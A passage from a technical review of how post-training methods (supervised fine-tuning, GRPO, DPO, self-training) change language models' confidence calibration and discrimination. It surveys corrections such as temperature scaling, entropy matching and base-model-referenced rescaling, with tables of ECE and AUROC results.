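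*Know When You're Wrong* trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a chat model with 4 billion parameters, for 1,600 steps each on 5,000 examples from each of seven tasks. Four tasks have fixed labels: answering yes/no questions about a passage, answering common-sense questions, classifying news by topic and choosing how a passage continues. For these, confidence was the probability of the chosen label divided by the combined probability of all the labels. The other three tasks were grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), trivia questions with retrieved documents and trivia questions without them (both TriviaQA). For these, the model wrote an answer and was then asked whether that answer was correct. Confidence was the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

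One copy was fine-tuned with supervision on the correct labels, on correct solutions the model had written itself, and on judgments of its own correct and incorrect answers. Another was trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The reward was 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. The last copy was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), using the supervised copy's training responses as the preferred responses.

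| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

ECE fell under both GRPO and DPO, and average AUROC fell only under DPO. The researchers nevertheless write in the abstract that both methods "degraded confidence reliability".

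GRPO lowered ECE by 0.028 and the error rate by 0.024, so most of the improvement in ECE probably came from fewer mistakes. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, warn of this effect, so they also measured overconfidence separately, counting only bins where confidence exceeded accuracy. When they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, its average confidence on competition maths rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence error rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

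Almost all of the drop in average AUROC under DPO came from GSM8K, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. The average over the other six tasks barely changed, from 0.812 to 0.811. The GSM8K drop is about four times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance, but the training pairs were unusual. For GSM8K and TriviaQA answers, the rejected response was an empty string, so these pairs trained the model to prefer a correct answer to no answer and never showed it a wrong one. Only the pairs for judging answers and choosing labels contrasted right with wrong. Preference tuning for chat models usually compares two complete responses, so it might affect AUROC differently.

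GRPO's steady average AUROC also combines changes in opposite directions. AUROC rose by 0.02 to 0.04 on the three tasks in which the model judged its own answers, and fell by 0.05 on news topics.

### Order among answers at "100%" confidence

The researchers also sorted each model's answers by confidence and divided them into tenths. These are the upper six tenths for TriviaQA without documents:

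| Tenth of answers | Original: confidence, accuracy | Supervised: confidence, accuracy | DPO: confidence, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1.000, 45% | 0.457, 44% | 0.294, 42% |
| 6th | 1.000, 59% | 0.644, 64% | 1.000, 62% |
| 7th | 1.000, 74% | 0.784, 81% | 1.000, 88% |
| 8th | 1.000, 82% | 0.860, 91% | 1.000, 87% |
| 9th | 1.000, 91% | 0.906, 96% | 1.000, 90% |
| 10th (most confident) | 1.000, 94% | 0.938, 98% | 1.000, 88% |

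In the original model, confidence was the same to three decimal places across all six groups, but accuracy doubled from the lowest group to the highest. The model was badly overconfident but still ranked these answers well, as the distortion hypothesis predicts.

After DPO, accuracy was about the same in each of the four most confident tenths of answers. AUROC on this task still rose slightly, from 0.829 to 0.851, because accuracy climbed more steeply through the middle of the confidence range. The way confidence was measured may have contributed to the flat region at the top. The researchers read only the 20 most likely tokens and counted all others as having zero probability. If "No" was not among the 20, confidence was exactly 1, so all such answers tied. Sharpening makes these ties more likely. They could also explain part of the discrimination lost on GSM8K after DPO, where the least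 confident tenth of answers was 82% right and the other nine were between 93% and 98% right, with no steady rise.

### Did supervised training uncover a ranking or teach one?

Supervised fine-tuning raised average AUROC by 0.073. Applying an increasing function to the original confidences could not have produced this gain. On TriviaQA without documents, AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.908 while accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points, so the increase in AUROC there didn't come from answering more questions correctly.

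The model may instead have learned a new skill. Its training data included its own answers, labeled right or wrong, so it practiced the judgment that the confidence score measures. GRPO rewarded correct judgments on the same tasks and reached an AUROC of 0.869 on TriviaQA, so the labels don't explain the whole gain. The researchers describe supervised fine-tuning as restoring reliable confidence that reinforcement learning had damaged, but they didn't test the base model, so we can't tell from their results whether AUROC returned to an earlier level or reached a new one.

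*Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) tracked two models' confidence on MMLU from the base version onwards. For Llama 1 7B, confidence rose during both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For Mistral 7B, it stayed the same during supervised fine-tuning and jumped during DPO. The Mistral result supports the view that DPO sharpens a true base model too, but a rise in average confidence doesn't show whether the ranking changed.

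### Why training on rewards sharpens probabilities

*Know When You're Wrong* attributes the difference to what each method optimizes. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning minimize log loss, which favours calibrated probabilities. Reinforcement learning maximizes reward, so it keeps moving probability towards any response with even a slight advantage.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose a model can't tell the questions in a group apart, and option A is right on 70% of them and option B on 30%. Let p be the probability it gives to A. Under log loss, the average push on A's logit is proportional to

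0.7 − p

which is zero at p = 0.7, so training stops there. Under reinforcement learning with 1 point for a right answer, the expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), and the average push is proportional to

0.4 × p(1 − p)

which stays positive until p reaches 1. A penalty for moving away from the starting model can stop the rise earlier, but its coefficient in this GRPO run was only 0.001.

DPO's loss depends on how much more likely the preferred response has become, relative to the rejected one, since training began. If A is the preferred option in 70% of the pairs, the loss is lowest when the odds of A have grown by a factor of (0.7/0.3)^(1/β). The researchers set β to 0.05, which makes this factor about 23 million. The loss does have a minimum in this example, but the probability of A at that minimum is far above 70%.

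Reinforcement learning can sharpen these probabilities without changing their order. If A is right 90% of the time on another group of questions, the push on A is 0.8 × p(1 − p), twice as strong as for the 70% group at the same p. If the 90% group starts with the higher probability, the 70% group can never overtake it, because the 90% group's probability would be rising faster if the two were equal. The order lasts until both probabilities are so close to 1 that the computer stores them as equal. A real model shares its parameters across questions, so the order isn't guaranteed, but the example fits GRPO's results, in which average AUROC hardly changed.

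### A threshold that hardly changes anything

Sharpened confidence can be hard to use even when it ranks answers well. The researchers built a system that answered a TriviaQA question and, if its confidence was below a threshold, retrieved documents and answered again. It kept the answer with the higher confidence.

| Threshold | Original: share of questions with retrieval | Supervised: share of questions with retrieval |
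|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| 0.7 | 29.0% | 57.6% |
| 0.9 | 30.6% | 83.5% |

With the original model, raising the confidence threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 barely changed how often the system used retrieval, because few answers had a confidence between those values. Always retrieving would have raised accuracy by 17.8 percentage points, but even a threshold of 0.9 raised it by only 10.6. With the supervised model, a threshold of 0.7 achieved 95% of the possible gain.

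A threshold much closer to 1 might have given the original model a wider range of retrieval rates, because accuracy still varied among answers whose confidence rounded to 1.000. Rescaling would also spread those values out. But retrieval was also better targeted with the supervised model, which gained 8.3 points by retrieving for 19.4% of questions, while the original model gained 7.9 points by retrieving for 21.5%.

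### Five rounds of self-training

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, studied a kind of training that adds no information about which answers are right. They had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia and factual questions, trained it on its own answers, and repeated this for five rounds. After each round, they tested it on the same 600 questions from a version of MMLU. They ran the main experiment three times with different random seeds.

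Developers often fine-tune chat models on text that models wrote, and this experiment isolates how such text affects confidence when it contains no outside corrections. The experiment is not chat training, because Qwen3-1.7B was already a chat model and no one compared the answers or rewarded the correct ones.

At the start, the model was right 57.3% of the time with an average confidence of 0.963. This left little room for confidence to rise, so Sumit and colleagues first fitted a temperature, about 10.5 on average, to bring confidence close to accuracy. They then kept the temperature fixed and measured how far confidence later moved from accuracy.

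Before self-training began, the model gave its chosen option a probability of at least 0.999999 on 283 of the 600 questions. Many of these would have tied if stored as ordinary probabilities, and any method that made them less extreme would then have appeared to improve the ranking. Using exact log-probabilities prevented this, because none of them tied.

| | Before | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
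| Accuracy | 0.573 | 0.567 |
| AUROC | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Accuracy of the most confident fifth | 0.867 | 0.800 |

Confidence drifted 0.049 above accuracy, while AUROC changed no more than chance would explain, so most of the change was a change in temperature. But the model made about eight more errors among the most confident fifth of its answers. That fifth contains only 120 questions, but average precision, which gives more weight to the most confident answers, also fell, from 0.782 to 0.741, and the drop was statistically significant in all three runs. A system that acts only on the model's most confident answers would have become less reliable even though AUROC was nearly stable.

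### Two causes of sharpening

Training on one's own answers might seem bound to increase confidence. Sumit and colleagues show that, in expectation, it doesn't have to. Let p(y) be the model's probability of answer y, and let ∇ stand for the gradient, which gives the direction in which each parameter would have to change to raise a quantity. If the model draws answers exactly from its own distribution, the average push on its parameters is

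Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always sum to 1. For example, a model that gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3 will draw A 70% of the time, and each such draw raises A's logit in proportion to 0.3. It will draw B 30% of the time, and each draw lowers A's logit in proportion to 0.7. The two effects cancel: 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.

The standard version of the experiment broke this balance in two ways. One was truncated sampling, a common setting that excludes the least likely tokens. At the cutoff used here, if one token has a probability of 0.96, the model always samples it. Training then raises that token's probability every time, because no other token is ever sampled to push it back down. Sampling had only one possible outcome for 73% of tokens at the start and 90% after five rounds, so the effect of truncation grew as the model sharpened.

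The other was that each round trained the model twice on the same answers. The first pass made the model more likely to give those answers, so by the second pass they were no longer fresh samples from its distribution.

Sumit and colleagues tracked the entropy of the model's answers, which measures how spread out the probabilities are and is 0 when one answer has all the probability.

| Training on the model's own answers | Entropy kept per round |
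|---|---|
| Two passes, truncated sampling | 79.5% |
| Two passes, exact sampling | 85.6% |
| Two passes over half the answers, truncated sampling | 88.1% |
| One pass, truncated sampling | 94.4% |
| One pass, exact sampling | 100.3% |

Training twice on half of the answers takes as many steps as training once on all of them, but it left the model with less entropy, so repetition has an effect beyond the amount of training. Removing both causes stopped the sharpening, although Sumit and colleagues ran that version only once. That model's confidence on the multiple-choice test still ended 0.073 below its accuracy, so steady entropy in written answers doesn't guarantee steady confidence elsewhere.

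### Matching entropy without new labels

If self-training mainly changes the temperature, a single temperature adjustment after each round should correct it. Sumit and colleagues chose the adjustment by entropy matching, setting the temperature so that the model's average entropy on the test questions equalled that of the calibrated starting model. They used labels to calibrate the starting model, but the method needs none after that.

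After entropy matching, ECE was within 0.010 of the ECE from a temperature fitted on labels for every training variant but one. The standard run needed little correction, and its ECE was 0.090 before and after matching. Matching reduced ECE more for variants that changed confidence a lot. For example, focal loss, which gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts confidently, left confidence 0.132 below accuracy. Matching reduced its ECE from 0.147 to 0.094, compared with 0.091 for the fitted temperature.

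Focal loss also raised AUROC to 0.742, and training on two different samples per question did the same. The improvement from focal loss remained after entropy matching, with an AUROC of 0.750 against 0.699 for standard training. Sumit and colleagues can't rule out that focal loss helped only because it made the model train less on its own answers.

Entropy matching suits self-training because self-training barely changes accuracy, so average confidence should barely change either. Chat training often raises accuracy, and a model that has learned more answers should be more confident. Restoring its old entropy could make it underconfident.

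### Models that reason before they answer

Many chat models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which changes what the probability of the final answer letter means. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, sampled reasoned answers from three Qwen3 chat models. In 95% to nearly 100% of these answers, the final letter had a probability above 0.99. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with text from another question that supported a different answer, the models switched to that answer more than 92% of the time and still gave it a probability close to 1. The final probability mostly shows which conclusion the preceding text supports, so it can be close to 1 even when the reasoning is poor.

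In the study by Yaldiz and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning cut the 8B model's ECE on common-sense questions from 0.168 to 0.060, while GRPO cut it only to 0.148. But the supervised models answered immediately and the GRPO models reasoned first, so the gap may be due as much to the reasoning as to the training. The paper doesn't report AUROC.

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, compared training methods at three points: before, during and after the reasoning. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of maths problems. For supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated correct solutions from a larger teacher model. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO and rewarded correct final answers. For on-policy distillation, the model wrote its own solutions and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each token.

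The study measured confidence as the average negative log-probability of the 20 most likely next tokens. This score is high when one token dominates, because the other 19 are then very unlikely. The score isn't a probability of being right, so the study has no ECE results and can show only how well confidence ranks answers.

Li and colleagues measured the model's confidence in its first token, before any reasoning, and tested whether it was higher for problems the model would go on to solve. They counted a problem as solved if the most common answer over many attempts was right. They then sampled 256 solutions to each problem and compared an ordinary majority vote with a vote among the most confident 10%.

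| Qwen2.5-7B version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, majority of all solutions | Accuracy, vote among most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, confidence before reasoning ranked problems in the wrong order, with an AUROC of 0.320. Reversing the ranking would give 0.680, higher than any other version, so the low score does not mean the information was lost. The change was not a simple sharpening, because the extreme temperature in Cacioli's test of image classifiers lowered AUROC by only about 0.05. The averages include small sets of competition problems, but AUROC also fell on the 500 problems of MATH500, from 0.613 to 0.255.

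The same reinforcement learning model benefited most from confidence once it had finished reasoning. These results are compatible because the test before reasoning compares different problems, while the vote compares solutions to the same problem. Right and wrong attempts had similar confidence at the start of a solution, and their confidence diverged only after the model had committed to an approach.

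Li and colleagues used confidence during reasoning to abandon weak solutions early. They stopped a solution when its recent confidence fell below a threshold, then measured accuracy among the remaining solutions. When they cut token use to 30% of the original budget, the supervised model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, rose from 18.8% to 26.9%. The reinforcement learning model reached 25.1% at half the budget but fell to 22.9% at 30%, probably because the system stopped some solutions before their confidence had become informative.

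On-policy distillation produced the clearest reversal. Early in a solution, confidence was higher for correct attempts than for wrong ones, but by the end it was higher on average for wrong ones. Choosing the most confident solution gave 53.2% accuracy, compared with 58.5% for a majority vote that ignored confidence. Measuring confidence over only the first 60% of each solution raised the accuracy of the most confident choice to 56.1%, so the early tokens held some useful information, though the majority vote was still better.

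### Which kinds of training acted like a temperature

Self-training had the effect closest to a pure temperature change, except that it added mistakes among the most confident answers. GRPO also acted much like a temperature change when researchers measured the probability of a label or of "Yes", since average AUROC hardly changed. DPO preserved the average ranking on six tasks and worsened it on one, perhaps partly because of ties. Supervised fine-tuning with labels improved both calibration and ranking, so it did more than undo sharpening.

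Reinforcement learning had a different effect when the model stated its confidence as a number. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trained the chat model OLMo 2 7B Instruct on questions that require combining several facts, and rewarded only right answers. Accuracy rose from 16.4% to 61.7%, and ECE fell from 0.79 to 0.38, which equals the new error rate. The model was therefore stating nearly full confidence almost every time, and its AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51. Adding a reward for calibrated confidence gave nearly the same accuracy, with an ECE of 0.09 and an AUROC of 0.58.

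Training that rewards calibration can worsen discrimination. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested three such methods and found that ECE and the Brier score improved during training while AUROC got worse. The models tried few different confidence values for each question. Adding a preliminary stage of supervised training on confidence roughly doubled the number of different values, and all three measures then improved.

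In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) traced one case of overconfidence to a single step in GRPO. They trained Qwen3-4B to estimate the percentage chance that disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual outcome, which favoured accurate percentages. AUROC here measures how often cases with a strong effect received higher percentages than cases without one.

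| Training method | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division by standard deviation | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO, an older reinforcement learning method | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

GRPO normally divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Once a model leans towards "yes", its rewards vary more when the outcome is "no", so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. In a simulation with known probabilities, this pushed every prediction to 1% or 99%. Sharpening this extreme created ties between predictions, which lowered AUROC from 0.82 to 0.75, while accuracy stayed at 75%.

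Removing that step would not calibrate a model that is rewarded only for right answers, because that reward pushes the model towards certainty with or without the step. But Bereket and Leskovec show that reinforcement learning can produce well-calibrated confidence if the reward depends on that confidence and the algorithm doesn't distort the reward.

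## Correcting a chat model by rescaling its own probabilities

If chat training only sharpens a model's probabilities, dividing its logits by one suitable number should make its confidence match its accuracy again. Several teams have tried this, and it often removes most of the calibration error on questions like those they used to choose the number. It works less well on other questions, and few of the teams checked how well the corrected confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

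### One temperature for three tasks

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) mainly studied base models in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, but they also briefly tested chat models that they had trained from those base models with RLHF. The chat models' confidence was far from their accuracy. Setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three sets of questions.

Dividing the logits by 2.5 undoes sharpening that raised every option's probability to the power 2.5. With two options, this sharpening turns a confidence of 0.7 into 0.89. In the formula for the optimum of RLHF, it corresponds to a reward that weights the reference model's log-probability by a = 1.5β, where β is the penalty.

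If the sharpening is uniform, the same temperature should work on all three sets, and it did. Kadavath and colleagues also point to an earlier test for gender bias, in which RLHF models scored much like a base model at a lower temperature.

They warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't correct. Some newer chat models need a much stronger correction, such as the temperature of about 10.5 that Sumit and colleagues fitted to Qwen3-1.7B. A high temperature doesn't by itself mean that information has been lost, as long as the stored log-probabilities still differ between answers.

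### A different temperature for every token

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* that a single temperature is too crude to calibrate a language model. Only a small share of the tokens in most responses carry an answer or a fact, so a temperature fitted to whole responses mostly suits the other tokens. They also found that overconfidence after RLHF varies by token type, and suggest that it may vary by topic.

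Their method adds a small network to the chat model. At each position, the network takes the model's last hidden state (the numbers from which the model computes its next logits) and outputs a number τ. The method multiplies every logit at that position by e^τ, which is the same as using a temperature of e^(−τ).

Xie and colleagues trained the network on a general collection of instructions and responses. Where the chat model's top token matched the response, they used the ordinary log loss, which favours higher confidence. Where it didn't, they set the target to an equal probability for every token in the vocabulary, which favours a higher temperature and so lower confidence. They tested the result on three unrelated sets of questions.

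| Chat model | Test | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, one temperature | ECE, temperature per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| Llama 2 7B | TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Llama 2 7B | TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |
| Llama 2 13B | MMLU | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.092 |
| Llama 2 13B | TriviaQA | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 |
| Llama 2 13B | TruthfulQA | 0.484 | 0.443 | 0.192 |
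| Qwen 7B | MMLU | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |
| Qwen 7B | TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 |
| Qwen 7B | TruthfulQA | 0.372 | 0.313 | 0.165 |

A single temperature usually helped much less, which seems to count against the idea of one uniform distortion. But Xie and colleagues fitted that temperature to every token of the general responses, so its weak effect on MMLU doesn't rule out a single temperature that would suit the answer letters.

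Much of the gain also came from the new loss. When trained with the ordinary log loss, as the single temperature was, the adaptive version had an ECE of 0.226 on MMLU for Llama 2 7B. Letting the temperature vary therefore accounts for 0.044 of the improvement over a single temperature, and the new loss's equal-probability targets account for the other 0.101. A fairer comparison would train a single temperature with those targets too.

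If different questions need different temperatures, as in the example with history and medicine, a correction needs information about the kind of question. The adaptive method gets this information from the hidden state, so it does more than rescale the model's output. It can lower the confidence of an answer because the hidden state resembles those that preceded earlier mistakes. Its success is therefore also compatible with the loss hypothesis.

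### Matching the base model on unlabelled questions

Choosing a temperature usually requires questions with known answers, which are expensive to collect in fields such as medicine. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the base model as a reference instead.

The simplest version of the idea is to give both models the same unlabelled multiple-choice questions and find the temperature T that brings the chat model's probabilities closest to the base model's. This means minimizing the average KL(p ‖ q) over the questions, where p is the base model's distribution and q is the chat model's at temperature T.

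This version can make the chat model badly underconfident, because the two models sometimes prefer different answers. Suppose that on a question with two options, the base model gives A 0.7 and B 0.3, while the chat model gives B 0.95. To match the base model, the chat model would have to give B 0.3, but no temperature can lower its preferred option below 0.5. The closest match is an infinite temperature, which gives each option 0.5. Every such question pushes the shared temperature up, even if B is correct and the chat model prefers it because of its training.

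Luo and colleagues generalise this result to k options, stating that the best temperature is infinite whenever the base model gives the chat model's answer a probability below 1/k. With more than two options, that condition isn't enough, because the average of the chat model's logits weighted by the base model's probabilities must also be no higher than their unweighted average. If the chat model's logits are 4, 3, 0 and 0 and the base model's probabilities are 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, the best temperature is about 3.6. It is finite because both models give the same two options the highest probabilities, but their disagreement over which of the two is more likely still raises it well above 1.

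Gains in accuracy cause the underconfidence. If a calibrated base model is right 65% of the time and its chat model is right 75% of the time, a chat model with the base model's average confidence will be underconfident by 10 percentage points on average.

The full method, disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA), discards the questions on which the base and chat models choose different answers. It fits the temperature on the remaining questions and applies it to all of the chat model's answers. On the questions it keeps, both models are right or wrong together, so the base model's confidence is a reasonable estimate of the chat model's accuracy. Entropy matching would keep a chat model's confidence too low if the model had become more accurate than the base model.

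The estimate is imperfect because agreement between the two models is evidence that an answer is right. Among answers to which the base model gives a probability of 0.6, those the chat model also chooses may be right more than 60% of the time, in which case a temperature fitted to them would be too high. On the discarded questions, where the models disagree, the chat model may be right less often than its rescaled confidence implies. These errors work in opposite directions, and in practice DACA did about as well as a temperature fitted with labels.

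| Chat model | Test | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, DACA | ECE, temperature fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | MMLU | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3 8B | MMLU | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | MMLU | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama 3 70B | MMLU | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MedMCQA (medical exams) | 0.218 | 0.039 | 0.041 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | MedMCQA | 0.266 | 0.017 | 0.018 |
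| Qwen2.5 14B | MathQA (maths problems) | 0.328 | 0.028 | 0.052 |

The MMLU figures are averages over 57 subjects, each scored separately. Small samples inflate ECE, which probably explains part of the error that remained after correction. Luo and colleagues also fitted a separate temperature for each subject, so those results don't test whether one temperature suits all subjects.

The MedMCQA results are better evidence for a uniform distortion, because DACA used one temperature for the whole test. More flexible corrections didn't improve on it. For Qwen2.5 72B, DACA's single temperature gave an ECE of 0.039, compared with 0.041 when each option letter had its own multiplier and 0.044 when the correction also mixed the letters' logits.

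OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4o's base model, so Luo and colleagues used small base models from other developers as references. GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA fell from 0.212 to 0.070 with Gemma 3 12B, 0.078 with Qwen2.5 7B, and 0.080 with Llama 3 8B. Rescaling with a single number removed about two-thirds of the calibration error, but the result can't show whether the correction restored the confidence of GPT-4o's own base model.

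The most informative comparison involves Tülu 3, a chat version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developer, the research institute Ai2, released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. On MedMCQA, DACA had these effects:

| Post-training so far | ECE, before → after DACA | Brier score, before → after DACA |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.149 → 0.046 | 0.237 → 0.213 |
| Then DPO | 0.251 → 0.054 | 0.282 → 0.212 |
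| Then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 0.252 → 0.060 | 0.282 → 0.212 |

DPO added 0.10 to the calibration error, and rescaling with a single temperature removed nearly all of it. The corrected Brier score was as good as that of the version without DPO. If DPO had destroyed much of the model's ability to rank its answers, the corrected score should have been worse, unless a rise in accuracy made up for it. This result supports the distortion hypothesis for preference tuning, but it leaves open whether supervised fine-tuning had already reduced discrimination relative to the base model.

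Luo and colleagues also report a benefit for selective prediction. They accepted only answers with confidence above a threshold, and accuracy was higher after DACA at every threshold they tried. But rescaling lowers confidence, so fewer answers pass the same threshold.

In the 400-answer example, sharpening raises the four confidence levels from 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 to 0.77, 0.93, 0.985 and 0.999. A threshold of 0.75 then accepts every answer, and 75% of them are right. Once the original levels are restored, the same threshold accepts only the top two groups, which are right 85% of the time. A threshold of 0.95 on the sharpened scores would have accepted the same answers. The correction helps someone who has to set a threshold without labelled questions, but a test of ranking would compare accuracy at equal coverage.

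### Moving a temperature to unfamiliar questions

In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a temperature fitted on one set of questions works on another. They used four sets of open-ended questions and measured the model's confidence as the average probability of the tokens in its response. The temperature worked well on the set used to fit it. For the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.023 on TriviaQA and from 0.453 to 0.046 on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries.

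Tan and colleagues tested three models and found that using a model's temperature from one set on another raised its ECE by an average of 0.089. The largest increase was 0.216. They attribute the increases to differences in accuracy between the sets.

A change in accuracy can have this effect even if the model ranks its answers equally well on both sets. Suppose every answer has a confidence of either 0.998 or 0.70. On both an easy set and a hard set, 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones have a confidence of 0.998, so the AUROC is 0.70 on each set. The model is right on 800 of 1,000 easy questions and 400 of 1,000 hard ones.

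| Confidence | Right on the easy set | Right on the hard set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 640 of 720 (89%) | 320 of 560 (57%) |
| 0.70 | 160 of 280 (57%) | 80 of 440 (18%) |

If the questions have two options, a temperature of 3 changes the two confidences to 0.89 and 0.57, which makes the model perfectly calibrated on the easy set. On the hard set, the same temperature leaves the model overconfident by 0.32 and 0.39, for an ECE of 0.35. AUROC is still 0.70.

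Fitting a new temperature on the hard set wouldn't fully solve this. On a two-option question, a temperature above 1 moves confidence towards 0.5 but never past it, and the calibrated confidence for the lower group is 0.18. Dividing the odds of being right by 6 would correct both groups. Platt scaling, which fits an added constant as well as a multiplier for the log-odds, can do this without changing the order of the answers. But it needs labelled questions from the new set, or some other way of knowing how far accuracy has fallen.

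The uncorrected scores in Tan and colleagues' study fit this explanation. Llama 3.1 8B's ECE ranged from 0.173 on TriviaQA to 0.526 on SQuAD, a set of questions written about Wikipedia articles. A temperature that removes the error on TriviaQA would probably leave much of the error on SQuAD. The failure to transfer is weak evidence that chat training destroyed the ranking within each set, but it does show that the model's confidence falls too little when the questions get harder.

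The fitting method also matters. On MMLU, Tan and colleagues found that a temperature fitted with labels reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5 7B's chat version only from 0.257 to 0.226, while DACA reduced it to 0.070. Both methods fit a single number, so if they rescaled the same probabilities, the labelled fit failed to find a much better temperature that was available.

### Averaging over different wordings

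A temperature can't correct errors that depend on how someone words a question. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 1,000 questions from each of TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They sampled 12 answers to each question and treated close agreement in meaning as high confidence. The 12 answers came either from a single wording of the question or from six wordings, with two answers sampled for each. They report AUROC, which they call calibration.

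| Questions and model | AUROC, one wording | AUROC, six wordings |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, base | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| TriviaQA, chat | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Natural Questions, base | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Natural Questions, chat | 0.681 | 0.731 |

With one wording, the chat model ranked its answers clearly worse than the base model did. Using six wordings closed about half of the gap on both sets without increasing the number of samples, but it hardly helped the base model.

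Cox and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in the answers came from the wording. With two wordings and six samples of each, the measured share would be about 17% for a model unaffected by wording. Both models were sensitive to wording, the chat model somewhat more so. The chat model's share was 38% on TriviaQA and 32% on Natural Questions, compared with 34% and 26% for the base model.

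This sensitivity to wording can make a sharpened model look more certain than it is. It may give the same wrong answer 12 times to one wording and a different answer to another. Sampling from a single wording misses that disagreement, and rescaling those samples can't reveal it. Averaging over wordings uses information from several prompts, so it can improve the ranking as well as calibration.

The other half of the gap might be a real loss, but it could have other causes. Each model answered the questions itself, so the two made different mistakes. Cox and colleagues also sampled from the Llama models at a temperature of 0.6, which sharpens their probabilities further. A chat model whose probabilities are already sharp may then give 12 identical answers to many questions, and those questions tie.

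Averaging over the order of multiple-choice options has a similar benefit. In Luo and colleagues' tests, a method that does this lowered the ECE of Gemma 3 12B's chat version on MMLU from 0.237 to 0.139 without labels or a fitted temperature.

### Low calibration error without discrimination

A corrected model can have an excellent ECE and no discrimination, like the example model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.75. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, demonstrated this with an image classifier that was right 85% of the time. They measured its accuracy on 10,000 images and used that accuracy as its confidence for each of 40,000 others. This reduced ECE from 0.094 to 0.002, while temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.026.

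The constant confidence had an AUROC of 0.5 by construction. It also raised the Brier score, calculated over all categories, from 0.227 to 0.275, while temperature scaling lowered it to 0.220. Chidambaram and Ge recommend always reporting the Brier score or log loss alongside ECE, since either would have exposed the trick.

A very high temperature can come close to the same result. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B with reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers, then asked it to state its confidence on medical exam questions. It answered just under 60% of them correctly. The best temperature was about 47.9, which squeezed stated confidences of 0.5 to 1 into the range 0.50 to 0.62, close to the model's overall accuracy.

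The researchers wanted a confidence threshold above which at least 75% of the model's answers would be right. But even the answers with a stated confidence of 1 were right only 66.6% of the time. Rescaling lowered their confidence to 0.62 but did not change their accuracy, so no threshold could reach the target. Another version of the model, trained with a reward for ranking its answers well, reached 78.9% accuracy, but only on the 3% of questions whose answers it accepted.

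*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) measured AUROC directly while changing the temperature of two models answering yes/no questions about whether one thing directly causes another. For a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, higher temperatures lowered both ECE and the Brier score but hardly changed AUROC, as expected mathematically for two-option questions.

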